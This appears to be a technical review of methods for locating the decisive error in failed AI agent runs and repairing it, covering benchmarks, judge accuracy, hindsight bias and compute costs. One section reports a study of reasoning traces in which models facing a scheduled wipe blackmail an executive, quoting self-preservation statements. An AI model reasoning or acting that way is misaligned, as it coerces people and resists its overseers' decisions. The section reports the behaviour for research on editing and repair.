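An agent run gives a judge more to check than a chain of thought does, because it records what each tool returned. For example, if a web page lists ten films and the agent's next message mentions nine, the judge can compare the two. But agent runs also contain many mistakes that do no lasting harm, and a serious mistake can look reasonable until much later. Failure attribution is the task of identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. The step is usually the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

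Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had three annotators look for every mistake in 50 failed runs. They counted only mistakes that all three annotators marked, and still found an average of 7.6 per run, only one of which was decisive. The agents later repaired 62% of the other mistakes, and 31% persisted to the end. The remaining 7%, such as a miscount of search results that no later step used, were never repaired but had no effect. A judge that can spot mistakes but can't tell which one was decisive can therefore easily pick the wrong one.

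### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses, from 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The agents were answering questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two older benchmarks that require web research or work with files. For 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled a team of agents to suit the question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs several specialised agents, including one that operates a web browser. These runs have 5 to 130 steps.

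Three experts labelled each run with the responsible agent, the decisive step and a written reason. They judged from the log whether correcting that step would have made the run succeed, without re-running the agents to check. If an agent had failed to find something online, they had to visit the same websites to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. The experts were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

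Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a judge to read a run:

- **All at once:** The judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** The judge reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** The judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half, until one step remains.

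The table shows how often GPT-4o named exactly the labelled step, with and without access to the correct answer to the task.

| Reading strategy | Algorithm-built teams, with answer | Algorithm-built teams, without answer | Magentic-One, with answer | Magentic-One, without answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
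| Random guess | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Later papers give the best step accuracy as either 14.2% or below 10%. Both are correct, because 14.2% is the average of the four step-by-step scores, while the lower figure covers only the Magentic-One runs, where the best score was 8.8%. The averages don't show that, on the short runs, random guessing was more accurate than all three strategies when the judge did not know the correct answer.

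Naming the agent was easier than finding the step. GPT-4o chose the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once, but an agent may act dozens of times in a long run. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the judge name an agent from the whole log and then check only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs from 7.9% to 12.3%.

On the Magentic-One runs, reading the whole run at once also came within five steps of the labelled error more often than reading step by step, 43.1% of the time compared with 33.6%. That may be close enough for a person deciding where to start reading, but an automatic repair needs the exact step.

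### Scores of newer models

Newer models do much better than GPT-4o. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The models named the exact step in 43–52% of the short runs by algorithm-built teams and 25–39% of the long Magentic-One runs. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so small differences between models mean little. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 beat the newer Opus 5 on the long runs, apparently by a single run.

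Small models may also hold information about the error that they don't use in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of seven small open models. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the classifier found the labelled step in 48% of the short runs, while the prompted model named it in at most 14%. On the long runs, the figures were 29% and 7%. But the classifiers were trained on labelled runs and the prompted models were given none, so the classifiers may have picked up regularities in the benchmark, such as which kinds of message tend to be labelled.

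Qi and colleagues compared seven models on 869 failed runs from seven test sets, two of which were the halves of Who&When. The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which have newer successors. Their accuracy at identifying the exact step labelled as the decisive error averaged 20–31%. A repair can also start slightly before the error, so Qi and colleagues then also accepted predictions up to three steps before the labelled step. The models still averaged only 40–44%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks with runs averaging 120 steps, they scored 13–26%.

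These scores may underestimate the models on long runs. Qi and colleagues limited each prompt to 16,384 tokens, which leaves about 137 tokens per step for an average SWE-Bench Pro run. Allowing more characters per step did not improve the results, but this does not show how the models would perform if the prompt included the whole run.

### Tracing an error back to its source

The steps that look worst in a failed run are often consequences of an earlier mistake. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, a customer wants to change a flight reservation and has 200 dollars to spend on extras. At step 25, the agent offers to upgrade only the outbound flight to business class, although the airline requires the same class for all flights in a reservation. The booking system then charges for two business-class seats, the payment fails, and the agent keeps trying other ways to pay before it transfers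 the customer to a human. The plan offered at step 25 could not have worked with any payment method, although the failed payments are the most visible errors.

A judge that scores each step separately tends to choose a late step as the decisive error, because late steps inherit the original mistake and add visible failures of their own. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this problem downstream contamination in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* Dependency-guided methods try to correct it by working out which earlier results each step used.

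Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, start by having a model describe how the task ought to proceed. The model sees the task, the agents' roles, their tools and the wrong final answer, but none of the steps in between, so the agents' own faulty reasoning cannot shape its expectations. FALAT then works as follows:

1. Summarise the run at several levels of detail and pick out suspicious steps.
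2. Label how each suspicious step relates to later ones. A later step may build on it, repeat it, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error.
3. Drop the steps whose effects the agents corrected or never used, and keep the three strongest candidates.
4. For each candidate, ask whether correcting it would have led to the right answer, and choose the earliest one that passes.
5. Compare the chosen step with the two steps on either side of it.

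The correction in the fourth step is a thought experiment. The model predicts what would have happened, and nobody runs the agents again.

With MiniMax 2.5 as the judge, FALAT found the exact step in 46.0% of the runs by algorithm-built teams. CHIEF, an earlier method that arranges the log into a causal graph, found it in 37.3% with the same model. On the Magentic-One runs, with DeepSeek V3.2, FALAT scored 29.1% and CHIEF 10.3%. Labelling the dependencies between steps accounts for only part of the gain. When Rafi and colleagues removed these labels from a version using GPT-5.4-Mini, accuracy on the short runs fell from 42.0% to 37.3%. Removing the layered summaries lowered it to 31.7%, so organising a long log seems to matter at least as much. A stronger judge can also make up for the missing structure, since the newest models that Zheng and colleagues prompted directly scored about as well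 as FALAT or better, although on fewer runs.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that tracking dependencies between steps helps find the decisive error. The method first links each step to the later steps that use it. Some links follow from the system's format, such as the link between a tool request and its result. A model has to infer others, such as the link between a search and a later calculation that uses a number from it. The model then reads the run in segments, with the current segment in full and the rest as summaries, and lists suspicious steps. For each one, it traces where the information came from and whether later steps adopted, amplified or corrected the error. Finally, the model is prompted to compare the candidates.

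In one Who&When run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. Step 12 retrieved a correct table, step 16 compared the rankings but left out *Demon Slayer*, and step 19 gave the total as five instead of six. That total would look plausible to someone who read only step 19. DeFA used the links from step 12 to step 16 and on to step 19 to check step 16's comparison against the table, and correctly identified step 16 as the decisive error.

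With GLM-5.2 as the judge, DeFA found the exact step of the decisive error in 52.7% of all Who&When runs. The best of seven other methods reached 43.5% with the same model, and reading the whole log at once reached 17.9%. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidates and evidence but hid the links showing how errors had spread, DeFA's accuracy fell to 40.2%, so the links helped the judge choose. But even with the links, DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps.

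Its score was much higher, at 80.3%, on text runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark made by planting errors in agent runs. But these runs seem easier for any judge, since GLM-5.2 scored 69.7% just by reading each one all at once. Many are short, and a planted error may stand out more than one an agent makes by itself. Planting errors means the location of each error is known, which matters for training and testing, but high scores on these runs don't show that a judge can debug long, naturally occurring failures.

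### Filtering out mistakes that did not matter

TrajDebug, a method proposed by Qi and colleagues, tracks what happened to each mistake. The judge must support every suspected mistake with two exact quotations, one containing the wrong claim or action and one containing the instruction or fact it contradicts. The method groups repeated instances of the same mistake, then checks whether the agent corrected it and whether it affected the final result. It drops mistakes that the agent corrected in time or that had no effect, and the judge chooses the decisive one from the rest. A correction doesn't count if it took more than half the run, because the agent may have had too little time left to finish.

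In the airline example, this process reduced 15 suspicious findings to nine separate mistakes and then to four candidates. One candidate was step 13, where the agent forgot a 30-dollar insurance fee. The judge rejected it because correcting the fee would not have made the upgrade possible, and chose step 25, the same step the annotators had chosen.

TrajDebug's exact accuracy averaged 34.1% across all seven test sets, compared with 25.7% for the same model prompted directly. A majority vote over 40 direct answers, which used about as much computation as TrajDebug, reached 29.6%. On SWE-Bench Pro, TrajDebug reached 24.4%, compared with 17.4% for a single direct prompt.

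The filter kept the labelled step in only 42% of the runs. The final judge could still choose a discarded step if it found strong enough evidence. More than half of TrajDebug's correct answers (197 of 363) were steps the filter had discarded. It is therefore hard to attribute TrajDebug's success to its tracking of which mistakes survived.

More accurate attribution has also made only a modest difference to the agents so far. In one test, a model wrote a hint based on the step each method identified as the decisive error, and the agent then retried its failed tasks. Overall success on three sets of tasks rose from 78%, 84% and 72% to 88%, 93% and 80% with hints based on TrajDebug, and to 86%, 90% and 78% with hints based on direct prompting. The test didn't include agents that retried without a hint, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the diagnosis.

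Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues score each step without prompting a judge. They measure how unusual the step looks in a model's internal representations, then use the model's attention to pass scores back from later steps to the earlier ones they drew on. With a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, this found the exact step with the decisive error in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs they tested and 34.5% of the long ones. The scoring doesn't require step labels, but they used some labelled runs to choose its settings.

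### Why the correct label is often unclear

The low scores on Who&When are partly due to the prompt. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the all-at-once experiment on the Magentic-One runs, but numbered the steps in the log and added a short version of the annotators' instructions. GPT-4o's step accuracy rose from 6% to 24%. With the original prompt, the judge had to count steps in a long log and was doing a slightly different task from the annotators.

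Ma and colleagues then reviewed the labels of 29 Magentic-One runs on GAIA questions and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. They found three causes of uncertainty, and some runs had more than one.

The most common cause, in nine runs, was that the agents had made several attempts. Ma and colleagues call each attempt a trial, which runs from one plan to the next and includes the actions that carry out the plan. In one run with four trials, the browser agent first looked for a page by scrolling and then tried a calendar on the site. Each approach failed for a different reason. The rule of choosing the earliest decisive error would select the first trial only if a correct action there would have been enough to solve the task. If scrolling could never have worked, the error to correct is in the choice of plan or in a later trial, and the log alone may not be enough to tell which.

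In five runs, two agents shared the fault. In the calendar trial, the orchestrator told the browser agent to click a control that did not exist. The browser agent clicked something unrelated and did not report that the control was missing. Either a better instruction or an accurate error message might have saved the trial, but the label can name only one agent and one step.

In the remaining seven runs, Ma and colleagues could find no clear error at the labelled step. The original annotators had discussed their doubtful cases until they agreed, but another group may still read the same log differently.

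| Judge | 15 runs with certain labels | 14 runs with uncertain labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 7% |

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o when the label was clear and worse when it was not. This suggests that some of its "wrong" answers were reasonable readings of an ambiguous run. But the sample is small, and Ma and colleagues noticed the unclear labels while comparing them with the models' answers, so those answers may have affected which labels they doubted. Unclear labels also can't explain all the errors, since both models missed about half of the cases with clear labels. Ma and colleagues concluded that a debugger should test a suspected step by changing it and running the agents again.

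Annotators also disagree about which step caused a long coding run to fail. Qi and colleagues collected 110 failed SWE-Bench Pro runs and gave each to three annotators, who could see which tests had failed and which steps three AI models had flagged. For 24 of the runs, no two annotators chose the same step, and Qi and colleagues left these out of the benchmark. In the other 86, pairs of annotators agreed on the step 67% of the time. Judges, which scored 7–24%, therefore have room to improve, but even a perfect score on these runs would not show what to do with the fifth of failures that had no agreed cause.

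### How knowing the outcome affects a judge

A judge that reads a whole run knows how it ended, which can make a sensible decision look like a mistake. Suppose an agent can take a price from a saved table, which leads to success 90% of the time, or search for it again, which leads to success 70% of the time. It uses the table, and the run fails. The judge may decide that the agent should have searched, and a test might seem to confirm this, because switching to a search would repair the run 70% of the time. But repeating the original choice would repair it 90% of the time, so the agent made the better choice and failed by chance.

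He and colleagues describe this as a problem of causal inference. To estimate the effect of an action, one should compare it with alternatives given only what came before it. Later steps and the final result are consequences of the action, so a comparison that takes them as given can produce misleading associations. He and colleagues predicted that judges who could see later steps would place the blame later in the run.

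They tested this on 70 runs of the coding agent whose steps they had also replayed. A GPT-5.5 judge evaluated each run twice with the same instructions, once seeing the whole run and its result, and once seeing only the first 60% and no result. With the full run, the judge chose a later step in 59 cases, the same step in ten, and an earlier step in one. On average, its choice moved by 54% of the run's length. On a smaller set of 23 runs, two other judges' choices also moved later with the full run, and the average shifts for the three judges ranged from 39% to 53%.

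Part of this shift was inevitable, because a judge given only the first 60% of a run can't select a later step. A judge choosing at random would move from an average position of 30% to 50% when given the full run, a shift of 20 percentage points. One that always chose the last visible step would move from 60% to 100%, a shift of 40 points. The measured shift is larger than either, so choosing the same relative position in a longer text doesn't fully explain it.

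That still does not prove a bias. The most important steps may have been in the last 40% of the runs, which the restricted judge could not see. The conditions also differed in whether the judge knew the outcome, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the later steps from the effect of knowing the outcome. A fairer test would let both judges choose only from the first 60% of the steps, and would vary separately whether they see the later steps and whether they know the outcome.

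Of the steps the judge chose from full runs, 90% had opened or revealed one of the files the agent was looking for, compared with 41% of all steps. Among these relevant steps, the judge preferred later ones. He et al. interpret this as a sign that the judge selects steps related to the answer, whether or not they changed the outcome. They could not check its choices against the steps' true effects, because their replays had failed to identify any step that reliably affected the outcome.

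Hiding the end of the run from the judge would create other problems. A decisive error is defined only for failed runs, so the judge needs to be told that the run failed. Later steps also show which mistakes the agent repaired. A judge that reads step by step and stops at the first mistake avoids hindsight, but it will often stop at one the agent later corrects. The judge could instead use the full run to find the mistakes that affected the result, then assess each one using only the information the agent had at the time.

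## Why correcting one step often leaves the error in place

After picking a step, the debugger corrects it and lets the model continue. This often fails even when the debugger has picked the right step. In Tyen and colleagues' experiment, most wrong answers stayed wrong after the researchers gave the model the location of its mistake. The model may repeat the original idea a few sentences later, or continue as if the correction were not there. The mistake may also come from an earlier plan that the correction doesn't change.

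### Removed ideas that come back

Deleting a sentence does not delete whatever led the model to write it. The problem and the earlier steps remain in the prefix, so the model may well arrive at the same idea again. Macar and colleagues measure this tendency as resilience, the number of times someone must remove a step's content before it stops reappearing. Their procedure for a given sentence is as follows:

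1. Have the model rewrite the trace from that sentence onwards.
2. Compare the meaning of every new sentence with the original and find the closest match.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold (the median in their data), add one to the score, go to the matching sentence, and rewrite from there.
4. Stop when no new sentence is similar enough, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the claim that one pen in four is free comes back with probability r after each rewrite. The average score is r/(1 − r), which is 1 if r is 0.5 and 19 if r is 0.95. A debugger who deletes such a claim once and gets the same wrong answer has learned little about whether the claim caused that answer, because the claim probably came back.

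Macar and colleagues measured resilience in 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight models. In the scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant reads that the company will wipe it at 5 pm and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds of deletion, sooner than any other type of sentence. Removing them for good barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that formed the plan had more effect on the outcome but were harder to remove.

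The method suits plans better than calculations. It compares sentences by meaning, so it would treat "The customer pays for 15 pens" and "The customer pays for 16 pens" as nearly identical, and a model that fixed its own count would appear to have repeated the mistake. The effect of removing an idea is also hard to estimate. Keeping only the rollouts in which the idea never returns selects them by their later text, and they may differ from the others in more than that idea. For example, in a rollout that never mentions blackmail, the model may have already turned to writing a polite farewell.

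### Inserted text that the model disregards

Debuggers usually write the corrected step themselves. Macar and colleagues call an edit off-policy if the model would not plausibly have written it at that point, and on-policy if it could have. They compared the two kinds of edit by inserting sentences meant to discourage blackmail, and did the same in a related whistleblowing scenario. The sentences expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, suggested an alternative, or otherwise prompted the model to reconsider.

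The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model's traces, or taken from the same model's traces in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences hardly changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour entirely.

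The researchers also classified how the text continued right after each insertion. The table leaves out cases where the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept its plan.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
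| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Sampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored about a quarter of the off-policy sentences. In one trace, it had just written that only the executive, Kyle, could start the wipe. After the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this", it immediately quoted an email about Kyle's keycard.

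But the off-policy sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as the sampled ones, so many of their effects must have faded before the final decision. A changed plan is also not always better. In another trace, the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" led the model to stop thinking about Kyle's passcode and consider exploiting his affair.

Given the same preceding text and the same inserted sentence, a model's next-token probabilities are the same whether a person or the model wrote that sentence. The difference in effect must therefore come from the wording. Sampled sentences tend to refer to what comes just before them, as when "However, that's speculative" followed a guess about who might have the passcode. A stock phrase such as "But I'm not sure" could apply to anything. Choosing inserted sentences using the model's token probabilities did not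 eliminate the difference, so fitting the context seems to take more than using likely words.

On mathematics problems, the pattern partly reversed. The model ignored handwritten sentences least often and sampled ones most often. Macar and colleagues suggest this may be because mathematical corrections depend less on context. Sampled sentences still scored slightly higher on a separate 0–5 rating of local change, at 3.84 compared with 3.49 for handwritten ones. The case against handwritten corrections is therefore much stronger for decisions than for calculations.

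### Edits that change how the model uses a step

An edit can also make the model rely less on the step it changes. Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University studied this in *Schrödinger's CoT* (2026), using sums of two three-digit numbers and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model. They put 256 traces into a fixed format. To add 435 to 111, for example, the trace first adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, and finally 5.

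The intermediate result 511 appears twice in this format, once at the end of the first addition and once at the start of the next. If the model uses the second copy, changing it to 611 should turn the following 541 into 641. Editing only the second copy had the expected effect in 21.1% of traces, editing only the first in 9.4%, and editing both in 100%. As in the free-pens example, each copy masked the effect of editing the other.

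Kang and colleagues then tested whether the model had been ignoring the number all along or ignored it because of the edit. They used attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. They recorded attention patterns from 20 other, unedited sums and forced the model to use those patterns on the edited traces. The changed number carried through to the next sum in 73.3% of cases, compared with 21.1% when attention could adjust freely. When they instead imposed patterns recorded from edited sums, as a control, the rate was 14.7%, so imposing a pattern was not enough by itself to produce the increase.

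These results suggest that the model normally relies on the number but shifts its attention elsewhere when the number conflicts with the surrounding text. An experiment that edits a single step can therefore underestimate how much the original trace depended on that step. A model processes text in a series of layers, and replacing the number's internal representation in layers 5–19 usually changed the next sum, while replacing it in earlier or later layers usually did not. Kang and colleagues think that the early layers detect the conflict soon enough for later layers to compensate for it.

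When the model could write freely after a planted error, it rarely followed the error to a wrong answer. In a sample of 60 hand-labelled continuations, the model openly corrected the error in 73.3% and carried it through to the end in 3.3%. In the remaining 23.3%, it returned to the right answer without first acknowledging the error. In one trace, the model made the false start 252 + 500, then subtracted 325 to get back to the right total. In another, it calculated 601 but then gave the correct sum, 901.

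All these edits put errors into problems the model could already solve, whereas a debugger puts a correct step into a trace that went wrong. If the rest of the prefix still supports the wrong answer, the same behaviour could work against the repair, because the correct number is now the one that doesn't fit. The study did not test this, and harder problems may force a model to rely more on its written steps. Still, it makes sense to correct every copy of a mistake in the prefix and regenerate everything that follows.

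### Plans and missing information

In other failures, the visible mistake has an underlying cause that remains after the mistake is corrected. In the earlier airline example, correcting any one of the failed payments would have left the impossible upgrade plan in place. A missing tool has a similar effect. Suppose an agent has to add up the figures on a scanned invoice but cannot read images, so it invents a figure at step 12. A debugger can supply the right figure, but the agent will have to invent the next one at step 15.

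*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that missing information limits repair. Its method, which repairs failed agent runs one step at a time, repaired 52.4% of failures on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, but only 21.9% on SealQA Hard, whose questions require web searches. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute many of the SealQA failures to gaps in what the agent had retrieved, which no rewording of a later step could fill, but they don't say how many. Retrieval can't be the whole explanation, because the method repaired 44.5% of failures on MedBrowseComp, a set of medical questions that also require searches.

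A misleading hint in the prompt, like those Macar and colleagues studied, can also cause the error. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with such a hint, which suggests that the model reconsidered less. In all these cases, the debugger has to change the plan, the tools or the prompt, or remove the whole failed branch.

### How CausalFlow repairs a run

Despite these obstacles, local repair sometimes works well, as it did on the repeated failures that Canale and Soulis collected. CausalFlow reports a lower rate of success on a wider range of tasks, with 555 of 1,299 failed runs repaired (42.7%). For each step sᵢ, a model proposes three small corrections. The method then redoes the later steps, or has a model predict how they would turn out, and calculates a causal responsibility score:

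CRS(sᵢ) = max(R₁, R₂, R₃)

Rₖ is 1 if the run succeeds with the k-th correction and 0 if it fails. A step counts as responsible if Rₖ is 1 for any of its three corrections. If several corrections work, the method keeps the one that changes the fewest words.

Bonagiri and colleagues compared this with two methods that revise a whole answer. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its answer and rewrites it. In Self-Reflection, the model is told that its answer was wrong, diagnoses the problem and tries again. The table shows the share of its own failures that each method repaired.

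| Benchmark | CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 52.4% | 2.9% | 21.3% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 41.2% | 80.3% | 56.4% |
| SealQA Hard (web search) | 21.9% | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web search) | 44.5% | 3.8% | 6.7% |

CausalFlow's GSM8K result is less impressive than it looks, because the repairs only made up for failures that its logging format had caused. CausalFlow requires the agent to log its reasoning in a structured format, which lowered its initial accuracy to 75.0%, compared with 88.1% for an ordinary chain of thought. The agent therefore failed 330 problems instead of 157, and CausalFlow repaired 173 of them, which brought the number of failures back to 157. On the two search benchmarks, the competing methods were at a disadvantage because they had to reuse one set of search results instead of searching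 again.

On MBPP, Self-Refine repaired nearly twice as large a share of failures as CausalFlow. It also made bigger edits. The similarity between the original and repaired text was 0.68, compared with 0.82 for CausalFlow. Self-Refine is the better choice for getting a working program, but smaller edits are more useful for understanding what went wrong.

CausalFlow's MBPP counts also don't add up. The paper lists 523 passes and 488 failures, which makes 1,011 problems, but gives the total as 947 in some places and 974 in others. If the number of passes is right, there were 424 or 451 failures, and the 201 repairs are 47.4% or 44.6% of them. The overall repair rate would be 44.9% or 44.0% instead of 42.7%. Neither correction would bring CausalFlow close to Self-Refine on MBPP.

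A bigger concern is that the method labels a step responsible if just one of three proposed corrections succeeds, and it never reruns the original step for comparison. Suppose a run failed by bad luck and every new attempt, from any step, has an independent 5% chance of success. If the method tests ten steps with three proposals each, the chance that it labels at least one step responsible is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Readers cannot tell from the score whether a correction removed a real fault or a new attempt succeeded by chance.

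Many of the successes are also predictions. The method ran the corrected programs on MBPP, but under the experimental protocol a language model predicted the outcomes on the other three benchmarks, which account for 354 of the 555 repairs (64%). One passage in the appendix instead describes the GSM8K checks as executed. Bonagiri and colleagues manually checked 30 repairs from each search benchmark and found that the model's verdict was right in 90.9% of the clear cases on SealQA Hard and 86.2% on MedBrowseComp. Adjusting for the errors lowers the repair rates to 19.9% and 38.4%, but it does not show what the agent would have done if it had continued from the corrected step.

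The prompt used to request corrections includes the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the share of proposals that succeeded fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on SealQA Hard and from 64.7% to 58.7% on MedBrowseComp. On MBPP, where tests can check a program, the share rose from 54.3% to 60.6%. Debuggers who don't know the answer can therefore expect fewer repairs on search tasks than the headline figures.

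### Two controls for a successful repair

When a run succeeds after a correction, a debugger still has to rule out two other explanations. The run might have succeeded if the agent had repeated its original action, and a correction at some other step might have worked as well. CausalFlow's experiments test neither possibility, but Zhang tested both on the 30 failed runs from the ALFWorld experiment.

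In each run, Zhang used a score, such as confidence, to choose one of the four fixed turns. The confidence score identified the turn where the agent had given its own action the lowest probability. Zhang then used the first bank of replays to find the alternative action that succeeded most often at that turn, and the second bank to measure that action's success rate, because the action that looks best in one set of replays may have been partly lucky.

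| Intervention | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Best alternative at the turn chosen by confidence | 10.2% |
| Original action repeated at that same turn | 1.7% |
| Best alternative at a randomly chosen turn | 6.9% |

Changing the action raised the success rate by 8.54 percentage points over repeating the original one (uncertainty interval 0.6 to 20.6), which is good evidence that the new action helped. Intervening at the turn chosen by the score beat intervening at a random turn by only 3.33 points (interval −2.1 to 13.3), so the score may have identified better places to intervene or may have been no better than chance. The comparison with a random turn is needed to separate the effect of the score from the effect of changing the action.

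Zhang divides the 8.54-point gain into three parts. Averaged over all four turns, the best alternatives succeeded 7.9% of the time and the original actions 4.1%, so a debugger who picked turns at random could expect to gain 3.75 points. At the turns chosen by confidence, the alternatives succeeded 2.34 points more often than their 7.9% average. The last 2.45 points came from the original actions succeeding less often at those turns than elsewhere, which makes the gain look larger without making the repaired run more likely to succeed.

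Two other scores gave similarly uncertain results. One, based on how likely each action looked once the outcome was known, produced the same gains as confidence, but it picked out the same turn as confidence in 23 of the 30 runs, so it adds little independent evidence. The other used a language model as judge. Its gain over repeating the original action was 5.0 points, with an interval that included zero.

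A follow-up on the same 30 failures used the score to choose from 1,324 turns instead of 120, with new replays. In the original setup, choosing the alternative by its replay results had beaten taking the first one on the list by 7.5 points. In the follow-up, this advantage was 0.8 points, and the interval again included zero. Zhang cautions that the follow-up changed both the available turns and the replays, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Even in the more favourable setup, about 90% of the repaired runs failed. A stronger agent might make better use of a corrected action, but the experiment covered only this small model in one environment.

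### Training on single-step corrections

*InT* (Intervention Training) uses local repair to produce training data, and its experiments include a rerun control. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compares its own failed trace with a reference solution, finds the first mistake, and writes one replacement step. *InT* discards any replacement that contains the final answer.

They tested these corrections on 334 competition problems that the model had failed in all 128 earlier attempts, and generated 32 rollouts from each starting point.

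| What the model continues from | Correct rollouts | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.10% | 40 |
| Steps before the mistake | 0.07% | 31 |
| The same steps and the original mistake | 0.07% | 29 |
| The same steps and a correction made without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
| The same steps and a correction made with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

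Correcting the mistake with the help of the reference solution raised the success rate about 22-fold over continuing from the original mistake, so chance can't explain the improvement. But more than 98% of the rollouts still failed. After the correction, the model still has to finish solving a hard problem, and it can make new mistakes. Keeping the steps before the mistake did not help by itself, since starting from the problem alone worked at least as well.

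Without the reference solution, the success rate was only about one-ninth as high, so the replacement step may have helped partly by passing on an idea from the solution, as well as by removing a mistake. A comparison on 176 problems supports this. The model answered 11 correctly when given an excerpt from the start of the reference solution as a hint, 18 when given a correction, and 25 when given both. The experiment had no control that placed the same idea at a different step, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the idea and how much from where it was placed.

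Low success rates matter less for training than for debugging, because the researchers could discard every correction that failed in all 32 rollouts, which left corrections for 1,076 problems. They trained the model on the steps before each mistake, followed by the correction, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. They left out the rest of each successful solution because including it made the model solve fewer problems.

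Before this training, the model averaged 25.1 on four sets of competition problems. Reinforcement learning alone raised the average to 32.0, and training on corrections before reinforcement learning raised it to 34.9. The paper reports averages of 21.2, 28.3 and 33.7, but these also include the training problems. The corrections helped, but ordinary reinforcement learning accounted for most of the improvement.

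Training on the reference solutions before reinforcement learning lowered the average to 21.2, below the untrained model's average. The researchers suspect that the solutions were too unlike what the model writes. The corrections, by contrast, were usually under 200 tokens in traces that averaged nearly 7,000, so the model had written almost all of the text in those training examples.

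## What repeated inspection and regeneration cost

*InT* spent 32 rollouts on each correction, at a step the model had already picked out. A debugger who doesn't know which step to correct has to repeat that kind of check along the whole trace. According to Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, the number of model calls grows as

T × F × N

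where T is the number of steps, F the number of kinds of edit, and N the number of rollouts per edit. CausalFlow, which tries three corrections once each at every step, has F = 3 and N = 1, so a 40-step run takes 120 continuations.

### Regenerating from every step

Continuations average about half the length of the original trace, because one from the first step rewrites almost the whole trace and one from the last step adds almost nothing. If the original has L tokens and the debugger uses one kind of edit, it generates about N × T × L / 2 tokens.

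Bogdan and colleagues used 100 rollouts per sentence on traces that averaged 144.2 sentences and 4,208 tokens. If each rollout regenerates half the trace on average, that is 100 × 144.2 / 2 = 7,210 times the original text, or about 30 million tokens for one trace. Comparing rollouts from before and after each sentence doesn't double this, because the rollouts from after one sentence are also the rollouts from before the next.

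A trace twice as long has twice as many steps and continuations twice as long, so sampling the continuations takes four times as many tokens, about 121 million. Reliably detecting a change of 0.10 takes 390 rollouts per prefix, which would require about 118 million tokens for the average trace.

Bogdan and colleagues analysed only the sentences before the point where more than 98% of rollouts agree on the answer. A debugger who also stops regenerating from later steps skips only the shortest continuations. If the answer settles halfway through the trace, this avoids half the steps but only a quarter of the tokens.

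Bisection saves much more when the trace has one sharp turning point. The debugger measures the success rate at the middle of the trace, decides which half contains the change, and repeats on that half. Eight prefixes are enough for 144 sentences, which takes about 1.7 million tokens at 100 rollouts per prefix. If the success rate declines gradually, bisection will still return a step, but that step will mean little. Du and colleagues found a gradual decline in most of the wrong answers they studied that were generated with thinking mode on.

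### Rereading the trace

Reading a trace takes much less compute than regenerating it, but the amount of reading depends on the strategy. Zhang and colleagues calculated the number of input tokens for each of their three strategies. A judge that reads the whole log once reads every step once. A judge that works step by step rereads the prefix each time, so by step i it has read 1 + 2 + … + i = i(i + 1)/2 steps. For a trace of 144 steps with no error before the last one, that is 10,440 steps. Binary search on the same trace takes eight calls and reads 144 + 72 + 36 + 18 + 9 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 289 steps.

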